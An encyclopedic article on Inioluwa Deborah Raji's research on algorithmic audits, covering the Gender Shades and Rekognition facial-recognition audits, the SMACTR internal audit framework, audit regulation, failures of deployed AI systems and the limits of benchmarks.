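# Inioluwa Deborah Raji on AI audits, accountability and existential risk

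## Raji's early audits of commercial facial recognition

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to test AI systems and hold their developers accountable for failures. Much of her work concerns the algorithmic audit, a structured check of an AI system against a stated standard, meant to inform a decision about the system or its maker. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), including Raji, describe an auditor as someone who evaluates a system against specific criteria and then provides findings and recommendations.

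Audits differ by who carries them out and who pays. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sorts them into three types to distinguish the auditors' incentives. In a first-party audit, the developer checks its own product. In a second-party audit, the developer hires someone else to check it. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the developer. Employees and contractors can usually see more of the system than third-party auditors can, but they also have more to lose from publishing a bad result.

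Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A legislator who starts from audits sees products already on sale that fail people an auditor can identify, and will tend to want required tests, access for outsiders and penalties. One who starts from existential risk worries about systems more capable than today's, and will tend to want limits on training them, tighter security at AI companies and research on keeping them under control. Both programmes include testing of models by outsiders, but they compete for legislative time. As evidence, auditors have measured failure rates, while people worried about extinction must rely more on forecasts and experiments with weaker systems.

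Raji came to that dispute from work on facial recognition. Do (2019) reported that Raji, then a fourth-year engineering student at the University of Toronto, audited commercial face software as an intern at the MIT Media Lab in the summer of 2018. Raji's CV lists a year in Google's AI research mentorship programme, paired with the company's Ethical AI team, then fellowships at the Partnership on AI, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, an initiative that exposes bias in AI products. From 2021 to 2025 Raji held fellowships at the Mozilla Foundation and led a team there on open-source audit tools. Raji began a doctorate at Berkeley under Benjamin Recht in 2021 and is expected to finish in 2026. The CV lists one Stanford post, a graduate fellowship at the university's RegLab, which Raji took up in June 2022 to work with lawyers on proposals for regulating audits.

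### Gender Shades and the repeat test

The 2018 internship built on an earlier audit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research. To begin with, they had no suitable set of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one established benchmark, the US government's IJB-A, and 86.2% in another, Adience. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a service could misclassify most of them and still score well.

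Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk; types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The dataset was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. The portraits were an easy test because the sitters were cooperative and faced the camera in reasonable light.

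Overall, the three services identified gender correctly between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru then reported subgroup error, the error rate for each group taken separately. It never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have affected the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied widely. There, Microsoft's service misidentified the gender of 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else.

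On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent the companies the paper with the company names taken out, following the computer security practice of warning a vendor privately about a flaw before publishing it. *The New York Times* reported the results, names included, on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at an academic conference two weeks later, together with updated results from IBM. The auditors deliberately named several competitors at once, so that a company that ignored the findings risked looking worse than a rival that acted on them.

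Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, asked whether any of this had changed the products. On August 21, 2018, they ran the same benchmark through the same three services and added two that the first audit had not covered. One was Amazon's Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police; the other came from Kairos, a small company that had engaged publicly with the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini had no inside access. They used each service as a paying software developer would, which let them test the model itself while staying within its advertised use. For each subgroup S they computed

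err(S) = misclassified faces in S ÷ faces in S for which the service returned a label.

Faces that a service failed to detect dropped out of the count, which flatters any product that misses faces altogether.

| Service | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
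| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Amazon's overall error rate of 8.66% is misleading because it averages together very different subgroup rates, each weighted by that subgroup's share of the test set. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces and had an error rate of 31.37%, so they contributed about 0.213 × 31.37 = 6.68 points of the overall rate. The other 78.7% of faces contributed the remaining 1.98 points, an error rate of 1.98 ÷ 0.787, or about 2.5%. This benchmark was deliberately balanced. With IJB-A's 4.4% share of darker-skinned women, the same error rate for that group would have added only 1.4 points to the total.

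Whether publicity caused the improvement is less clear. Raji and Buolamwini had before-and-after figures for the three named companies but only "after" figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can compare the two groups' rates of progress. Amazon may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, which is consistent with a response to the audit, but lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove. When the first audit came out, a developer at one of the audited companies told MIT News that its new model had taken eight to nine months to develop and was not "specifically a response to her paper." That work would have begun well before the private warning in December 2017.

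Still, all three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades in their announcements. The same developer told MIT News that the company had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including the benchmark. The audit very probably steered work toward this gap, but its design makes it impossible to separate the effect of public naming from that of the private notice or work already under way. The audit did establish that the gap was fixable, which undercuts any claim that darker skin is too hard to photograph well enough.

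### The dispute over Rekognition

Amazon criticized the study the day after it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, AWS, called it misleading on several grounds in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

The first objection was about which task the audit had tested. Rekognition had one feature for facial analysis, which labels attributes such as gender or a smile, and another for facial recognition, which matches one face to others. Police use facial recognition, but Raji and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, and Wood argued that nobody can judge one by the other. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, sided with Amazon in its *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that nearly all press coverage had confused the two.

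They were right to distinguish guessing gender from matching faces. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that police searches go wrong 31% of the time. Biometric Update reported Buolamwini's reply that any system that analyses faces needs a check for harmful bias, and that even a highly accurate one invites abuse. Other tests examined matching itself. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had shown Rekognition falsely matching 28 members of Congress. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on confirming whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, and often most common for African-American women. NIST's results described the industry but could not settle the matter for Rekognition, which Amazon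 said no one could download and test outside its own cloud.

Wood's second objection was that the study had not disclosed what confidence threshold it used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each result, and Amazon advised police to act only on matches scoring 99% or more. IBM rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark and reported an error of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, against the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The results differed because IBM counted only results above 99% confidence, while the auditors took whichever gender the service scored higher. In the 2017 test, the IBM service's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but went as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A high threshold would therefore exclude many of the faces the service was more likely to misclassify.

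A threshold also helps only if customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, a police customer of Rekognition, said in a statement quoted by Biometric Update, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) later accused Amazon of manipulating its accuracy figures by re-testing at a high threshold while police customers worked at a much lower default. Their practical argument was stronger than Amazon's, since police searches used the default setting and not the recommended one, though "manipulating" is a strong word for a company quoting its own documented advice.

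Amazon's best argument was that the audit had tested an older version of its software. Wood said Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the August test, and that an internal check on more than 12,000 images across six ethnic groups had found no significant difference in gender accuracy. That check sorted people by ethnicity rather than skin type, so it did not repeat the original measurement. Later outside evidence still points in Amazon's favor. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Rekognition again in October 2019 on a different set of photographs and found a gap of only half a percentage point in gender accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups. If the November update produced the improvement, the audit's publication in January 2019 cannot have caused it, though earlier criticism might have.

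By spring 2019 the argument had moved from error rates to whether Amazon should sell Rekognition to police at all. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 AI researchers had signed an open letter calling on Amazon to stop. The number had grown to about 45 by the time Computerworld published *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Apart from accuracy, they complained that no law or required standard kept Rekognition from infringing civil liberties, an objection reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*.

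Amazon kept selling to police for another year. In June 2020, amid racial justice protests across the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft said it would not supply police until Congress passed a law, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. Given the timing, the audits don't deserve all the credit, but they supplied numbers for people already pressing the companies. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to withdraw from the police market, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies.

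### The audits under scrutiny

Auditing or fixing a facial recognition product requires photographs of real people. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM's contact with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million images for studying the diversity of human faces. IBM took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The uploaders had shared them under open licences, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

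Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which together held about 145 million images of 17.7 million people, and divided the history into four periods. Before 1996, researchers mostly hired models and photographers, and datasets averaged only about 2,000 images. In 1996 the US Defense Department and NIST released FERET, a $6.5 million collection that grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, all taken in organised photography sessions. Papers from these years often recorded the subjects' informed consent. NIST described the volunteers in a 2000 test as people "who had been briefed on the purpose of their participation."

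Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was a turning point. Its makers gathered more than 13,000 images from the web, with the variety of pose and lighting that studio sessions lacked, and many others copied the method. In 2014 Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace, a neural network, on four million photographs from the company's users and came close to human performance. Demand for data jumped, and datasets from the years after 2014 averaged 2.6 million images, against about 46,000 in the period before. Raji and Fried found that dataset makers working at that scale could no longer manage consent or even record who was in the collection. Some looked for children's faces by typing "baby" or "teenager" into an image search.

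Greater scale did not make the scores more trustworthy either. DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset that one earlier estimate put at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Raji and Fried compared NIST's announcement of a 0.2% failure rate with eight police trials in London between 2016 and 2018, in which 96% of the identifications were false. These figures measure different things. NIST's is the rate of failed searches on a benchmark, while the police figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, which will be high whenever few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. Governments paid for much of the early testing because they wanted to identify suspects, and Raji and Fried argue that this aim shaped both the tasks and the data throughout the field's history.

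*Saving Face* applied the same concerns to the auditors. Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and three researchers at Google built a new benchmark, CelebSET, from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 in each of the four skin-and-gender groups, and used it to show what could go wrong with audits like their own. They had no practical way to ask the celebrities for consent. Balancing the set also exposed Black celebrities disproportionately. The source collection held far fewer of them, so their pictures were twice as likely to be included as those of white celebrities.

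Raji and colleagues also suggest, based on their test results, that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test. On gender, which the earlier audits had tested, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, but 19.10 at Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited. On guessing age, which the earlier audits had not covered, the gap was more than 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, with darker-skinned women worst served at both, and 11.21 points at Clarifai. The pattern at Microsoft and Amazon fits the suggestion, but neglect is not the only possible explanation. Age is also a harder task for all three services, and the average ages of the celebrities in the four groups differed by up to nine years.

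Vendors can also fit their products to the test. CelebSET came from a public collection, so any company could add the same pictures to its training data and make the benchmark worthless. Publishing the details readers need to judge an audit also helps vendors prepare for it. Some companies responded by restricting access to their products. In September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the 2019 audit. Both moves kept casual developers away from flawed software but made it harder for outsiders to check a product that business customers might still be using.

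A more basic objection to improving scores on gender classification was that even correct labels can do harm, by enforcing stereotypes or excluding people who are neither male nor female. Face checks had already locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. Several bills in Congress at the time treated audit results as a possible basis for certifying the technology. Raji and colleagues warned against this. They called their own benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over" and argued that a bad result could justify halting a product, but even a good one could not justify deploying it.

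They wanted auditors to examine how a company builds and tests its software, as well as the finished product's errors. Their model was tax enforcement. Studies in Australia and Malaysia had found that companies paid more tax when auditors checked how they prepared their accounts as well as the documents they submitted. But tax inspectors can demand to see a company's books, and Raji and Buolamwini had only a customer's access to Rekognition.

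## How audits inside companies work, and what outside auditors need

A company's own staff can see the training data, design documents and unfinished models that Raji and Buolamwini never saw. They can also examine a system before launch, when its faults have not yet hurt anyone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for using that access. Raji was then at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, and her eight co-authors were at Google.

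They borrowed from industries where inspection is routine. Makers of medical devices keep a design history file, which records how they designed and tested a product and what risks they found. Aerospace engineers use Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a design could fail, work out the effects of each failure, and try to remove the causes. AI developers work faster and write less down, so auditors may have to reconstruct records that a device maker would already have.

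### The five stages of SMACTR

The procedure checks a product against the company's own declared ethical principles. Its name, SMACTR, stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. "Artifacts" are the documents a project produces along the way.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, company principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment | An ethics board records its views |
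| Mapping | Past design records, staff interviews | Map of the people and systems involved, first FMEA | None stated |
| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets, other development records | Checklist of required documents | Auditors can sometimes demand missing records |
| Testing | The system itself, risks ranked in the FMEA | Test results, ethical risk chart | None stated |
| Reflection | Test results, company principles | Final risk analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report | The company decides, with the audit as advice |

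Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, and its two clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. At the scoping stage, the booth seems to risk little more than annoying or excluding customers, while a bad screening tool could leave a child to die or break up a family. An internal ethics board, which includes independent experts and people from marginalized groups, reviews the proposed uses.

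During mapping, the auditors interview engineers and record who was responsible for what. The first FMEA reveals a less obvious problem with the booth, which may not work for people with autism or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual. For the screening tool, false alarms would overwhelm staff and could separate families, while missed cases would leave children in danger.

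The auditors then collect documents such as model cards and datasheets. A model card is a short description of how developers built a model, its intended use and how well it works for different groups. Margaret Mitchell, Raji, Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it. The booth's model card lists the risk that someone might mistake a smile for happiness, and the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under. Raji and Jingying Yang tried to make such records standard across the industry through ABOUT ML, a Partnership on AI project begun in 2019 that covered the whole life of a machine learning system. But developers usually write these documents themselves, so an auditor who relies on them sees mainly what the developers thought to measure.

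In testing, the auditors try to make each system fail. They show the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and give the screening tool varied user profiles to see whether it associates risk with race or poverty. They rate the risk of each failure high, mid or low, based on its likelihood and the harm it would do. The smile detector proves less accurate for some underrepresented groups, and both products raise privacy concerns because one uses face data and the other children's records.

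Reflection, the last stage, leads to different outcomes for the two products. Company X could reasonably go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off by default and asking customers for permission. It may delay or cancel the screening tool. But the framework gives the auditors no veto and doesn't settle how similar error rates must be across groups for a product to pass. The company, which also writes the principles and employs the auditors, therefore sets the pass mark and makes the final decision.

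Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company and warned that audits could turn into reputation management. They saw internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. Internal reviews can still stop a product, as when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after one found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, describes this case as an exception, because the public rarely learns what internal auditors find.

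### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the framework, led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked for an explanation, set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them.

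Google treated this as a resignation and ended Gebru's employment immediately that December. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper too late for proper review and had ignored relevant research. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru denied resigning and said Google had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

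Raji took the researchers' side. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) states that Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of language models that later proved critical to its product plans. It cites this as an example of the conflict of interest facing internal auditors, without giving Google's account. The point holds whether or not Gebru resigned, because in both accounts managers with a commercial stake decided whether employees could publish criticism. But the dispute was about publishing research, so it is weak evidence of how often internal auditors fix a product before launch.

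Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the conflict. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue set the scope, handled publicity and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report.

### Evidence from audits in other industries

Raji and three Stanford co-authors looked at how finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields organize audits. They compared how each scheme chose its targets, kept auditors independent, gave them access, set professional standards and acted on the results. They concluded that when a company picks and pays the auditor and controls the auditor's access, the audit may differ little from one the company does itself.

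The evidence is strongest on auditors' independence. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed, partly because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, feared losing a client that also paid it for consulting. Drivers who can choose where to have their cars inspected tend to choose lenient inspectors. In nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, monitors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Requiring auditors to rotate has a more mixed record, because an auditor who keeps returning also gets to know the business.

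Raji and colleagues also cite a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the factories they audited. The trial also assigned these auditors to factories at random and had other inspectors recheck their readings, so its results support changing the whole arrangement but don't show how much changing who pays the auditors would achieve alone.

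Every audit scheme that Raji and colleagues compared gave auditors some access to confidential information, but AI auditors often have to gather their own evidence and risk a lawsuit. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as a reason for refusing access, because NIST already tests face recognition through an interface that protects companies' models. The timing of inspections also matters. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards around the time of inspections, which suggests that advance notice gives hospitals a chance to tidy up.

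Auditors also need to know where to look. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did in later inspections, but people in poorer neighborhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad streets. A regulator that relied on complaints alone would miss some of the people most in need of help. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents, with efforts to reach people who would not otherwise report. They also want auditors to ask narrow questions, because it is easier to test whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule in the Fair Housing Act than whether it is "biased."

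One study found that food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Several studies found that government licensing did not improve the quality of accountants or dentists, so Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body. One study found that publishing results made food businesses follow the rules more often, but others found inflated grades or no benefit.

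These comparisons help more in deciding who should pay an auditor than what the auditor should measure. An inspector can check a factory chimney's emissions by taking a second reading, but people who disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a hiring tool may draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

### Which AI audits have had consequences

Raji also co-wrote three studies of AI auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organizations involved in AI auditing, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Fifty-six respondents had personally worked on an audit. Of these auditors, 80% had recommended changes that never happened, and 65% of those who answered a question about unmet needs lacked a commitment from the audited organization to fix problems by a deadline. Only 7% used a standardized framework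 and set of tools.

No internal auditor in the survey lacked the necessary access to data or technical details, against 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of third-party auditors. These percentages come from small groups, with only 11 third-party auditors among the respondents. Support for legally required audits was far less ambiguous, at 95%, although people who audit for a living have an obvious interest in such a law. The six recommendations were to

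- require independent audits against clear standards;
- tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them;
- disclose key findings for peer review;
- consider real-world harm and set up standard ways to report it;
- involve the people most likely to be harmed;
- evaluate auditors formally, and possibly accredit them.

In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues studied which audits had made a difference. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, then examined selected work by journalists, campaigners, government agencies, law firms and consultants. Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup inspired official action, including a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its audience-targeting tools for housing advertisements. Foxglove, a nonprofit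 law firm, helped reverse the use of an algorithm to grade British students' A-levels. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million over its use of children's data.

Academics more often stopped at measurement. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of abstracts for audits of products, models or algorithms, while "accountability" appeared in 14%. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic studies but chose prominent examples from other fields, so the comparison is uneven. Two successful newsrooms cannot show how often journalists' audits typically succeed. The researchers also observed that audits had more effect when they named a specific product and asked for specific changes. Raji and Buolamwini had explained the response to their facial recognition work in the same way. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) builds on the study to argue that auditors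 should state what problem they are addressing, what they want to achieve and how they will measure it.

The third study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), came from Raji's team at the Mozilla Foundation. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 tools, a total that rose to 435 in the final version. Of the original 390, 184 helped auditors set or manage standards, 116 helped them analyze performance, 43 helped find harms, 42 collected data, 13 supported advocacy, 12 provided controlled access to models or data, and two helped communicate results. A summary table in the paper gives slightly higher counts for most stages, but the pattern is the same.

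The interviews are better evidence of what auditors lack than the shortage of advocacy software is, since a campaign may need lawyers and money before it needs software. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one auditor told Ojewale and colleagues. But a journalist warned that "inside access can actually be a trap," because a company controls what the people it lets in can see. The journalist preferred to study a system's effects from outside and wanted an exemption from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, more than a promise of access from the platforms.

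Raji's handbook chapter *The Anatomy of AI Audits* covers an audit's form, process and consequences. *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, a report from the Algorithmic Justice League that Raji co-wrote, considers what AI auditors could learn from programs that pay hackers to report security flaws. Twitter tried this approach in 2021 on its image-cropping algorithm.

### Raji's proposals and audits required by law

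Raji's papers together call for legally required audits, access for qualified outsiders and accreditation of auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues suggest an oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise financial auditors. The AI board could vet auditors, punish misconduct and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they examine. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditors, or a central fund could pay them. Reports would go into a registry, with summaries available to the public or to approved readers. Access would extend beyond universities to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. Professional standards would help define when auditors deserve legal protection, an idea Raji later pursued in a proposed safe harbor for AI researchers. US and EU authorities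 have cited comments on audit policy from Raji's Mozilla team.

Other auditors are less keen on parts of this plan. The respondents in *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked 13 possible regulations and put formal accreditation and a central body to oversee AI systems among the bottom three. Most preferred to leave regulation to agencies that know a particular industry. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that laws would define an audit too narrowly. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing company Parity, feared that a vague requirement would attract disingenuous firms.

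Kak and Myers West (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in the AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape*. They argue for moving beyond audits, which can entrench the companies under review. A large company can afford compliance more easily than a small rival and can present a passed audit as proof of good conduct. Auditors may also assume that a product should exist. Ojewale and colleagues, including Raji, make a similar point: someone can carefully measure the accuracy of software that supposedly predicts criminality without asking whether anyone should use it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) adds that established audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital are shaping the new industry.

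Paying auditors from a central fund would address the conflict of interest but not AI Now's larger complaint. Addressing that would require giving a regulator the power to ban a product regardless of its audit score. Evidence from an audit can support a ban, but a law that requires only the audit leaves the company free to keep selling the product whatever the audit finds. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) offers a partial remedy for Europe, arguing that researchers and civil society groups should conduct audits alongside the formal checks in EU law.

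New York City has had the weaker kind of law since July 2023, when Local Law 144 began requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two about these tools in about two years. *Outsider Oversight* would predict this weakness in complaint-led enforcement, because job applicants often can't tell that software rejected them.

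The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors. The act also gives outside researchers rights to data, and enforcement of those rights has been firmer. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine supports Raji's emphasis on legal access, although the Commission acted on its own investigation, not on a finding by X's paid auditor. Checks under the EU's separate AI Act have less of a track record. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

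## Whether AI systems work, and whether benchmarks can show it

New York's law makes employers check whether a hiring tool favors one group over another, but not whether it picks good employees. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debate about AI policy routinely skips the question of whether a system works. Scholars, journalists and officials assume that a system on the market does, then argue about whether its use is ethical. Raji, Kumar and colleagues want to start with functionality, meaning whether a deployed system does the job it was sold to do.

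From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud automatically. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. By then it had seized wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused had gone bankrupt. If MiDAS had been wrong 93% of the time for every racial group and both sexes, an auditor looking only for differences in error rates between groups would have found nothing to report, even though the system would still have harmed innocent people.

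Raji, Kumar and colleagues used case studies of failed systems to sort the failures into four groups. The table gives a real case for each group.

| Group | What goes wrong | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data can't support the prediction, or nobody can get data that would | In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a photograph of a face |
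| Engineering failures | Developers make a mistake in the design or the code, or leave out a safety feature | Arkansas's software for allotting home care mishandled cerebral palsy and miscalculated hundreds of people's hours, mostly downward |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, users do something unexpected, or someone attacks the system | In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm after COVID-19 changed its mix of patients |
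| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the product can do | DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers |

The groups need different remedies. Newer data might fix the sepsis alarm, but no amount of data will make it possible to detect criminality from a face. In the AI Now Institute's *Skewed grading algorithms fuel backlash beyond the classroom*, Raji complained that people respond even to well-supported criticism with small fixes instead of reconsidering whether a system is fit for its purpose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the taxonomy and warned that some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test before then can't establish whether a product works.

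The cases all began with a failure, so they don't measure how often AI fails. They do show that public agencies have relied on AI systems before anyone had established that the systems worked.

Treating a failed system as a faulty product also makes laws that predate AI relevant. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, without having to prove discrimination. It did so in 2024 against DoNotPay, which agreed to pay $193,000. Product liability law lets injured people sue a manufacturer over a bad design or a missing warning. American courts have often doubted that software counts as a product, but the EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes it.

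Neither kind of law would have done much for the people MiDAS accused. They hadn't bought anything from its developers, and product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost money. They sued the state under Michigan's constitution instead and settled for $20 million. Government buyers could prevent some of these cases by refusing to pay until a vendor proves that its system works. Raji lists procurement as a research interest alongside consumer protection and product liability.

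### What a benchmark can measure

Vendors often offer a benchmark score as proof that their system works. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule used to compare AI models. Its construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test, for example, has good construct validity as a test of spelling but very little as a test of novel writing.

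In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no benchmark can validly measure anything as broad as language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. One room holds carrots, another holds things you find on a wall, and a door labeled "Everything Else" leads outside.

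Their first example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The creators took their categories from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose, so the categories include particular dog breeds alongside "New Zealand beach." Objects tend to be centered in the pictures, which they often aren't in real life. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and even spices.

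The second example, GLUE, is a suite of English tests meant to encourage general language understanding. Its makers collected 30 proposals from colleagues and cut them to eight or nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. All the tasks involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. They leave out pragmatics (how context changes what a speaker means) and do not properly test negation.

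Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, however well its data is chosen, because every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's perspective. If they mean that a finite test can never support a broad conclusion, that goes too far. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand because they know which population they are sampling. Nobody has defined the population of questions for "language understanding." But a developer who claims only that a model can transcribe Spanish phone calls can define the population of calls, and Raji and colleagues support benchmarks for narrow tasks like this.

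They also acknowledge what the broad benchmarks achieved. The deep learning boom depended on ImageNet, and developers first showed on GLUE how good the language model BERT was. But companies have used the scores to make much bigger claims. In January 2021, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI." Baidu cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

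For broader questions, Raji and colleagues recommend methods that look for failures instead of picking a winner. Testers can

- write test items to cover each part of a problem, including pairs of nearly identical examples where a model gets one right and the other wrong;
- study the errors themselves, break results down by group, or change one detail, such as a person's identity, to see whether the answer changes;
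- remove parts of a system one at a time to learn what each contributes, which is called ablation testing;
- measure other properties, such as energy use, memory and stability when the training data changes.

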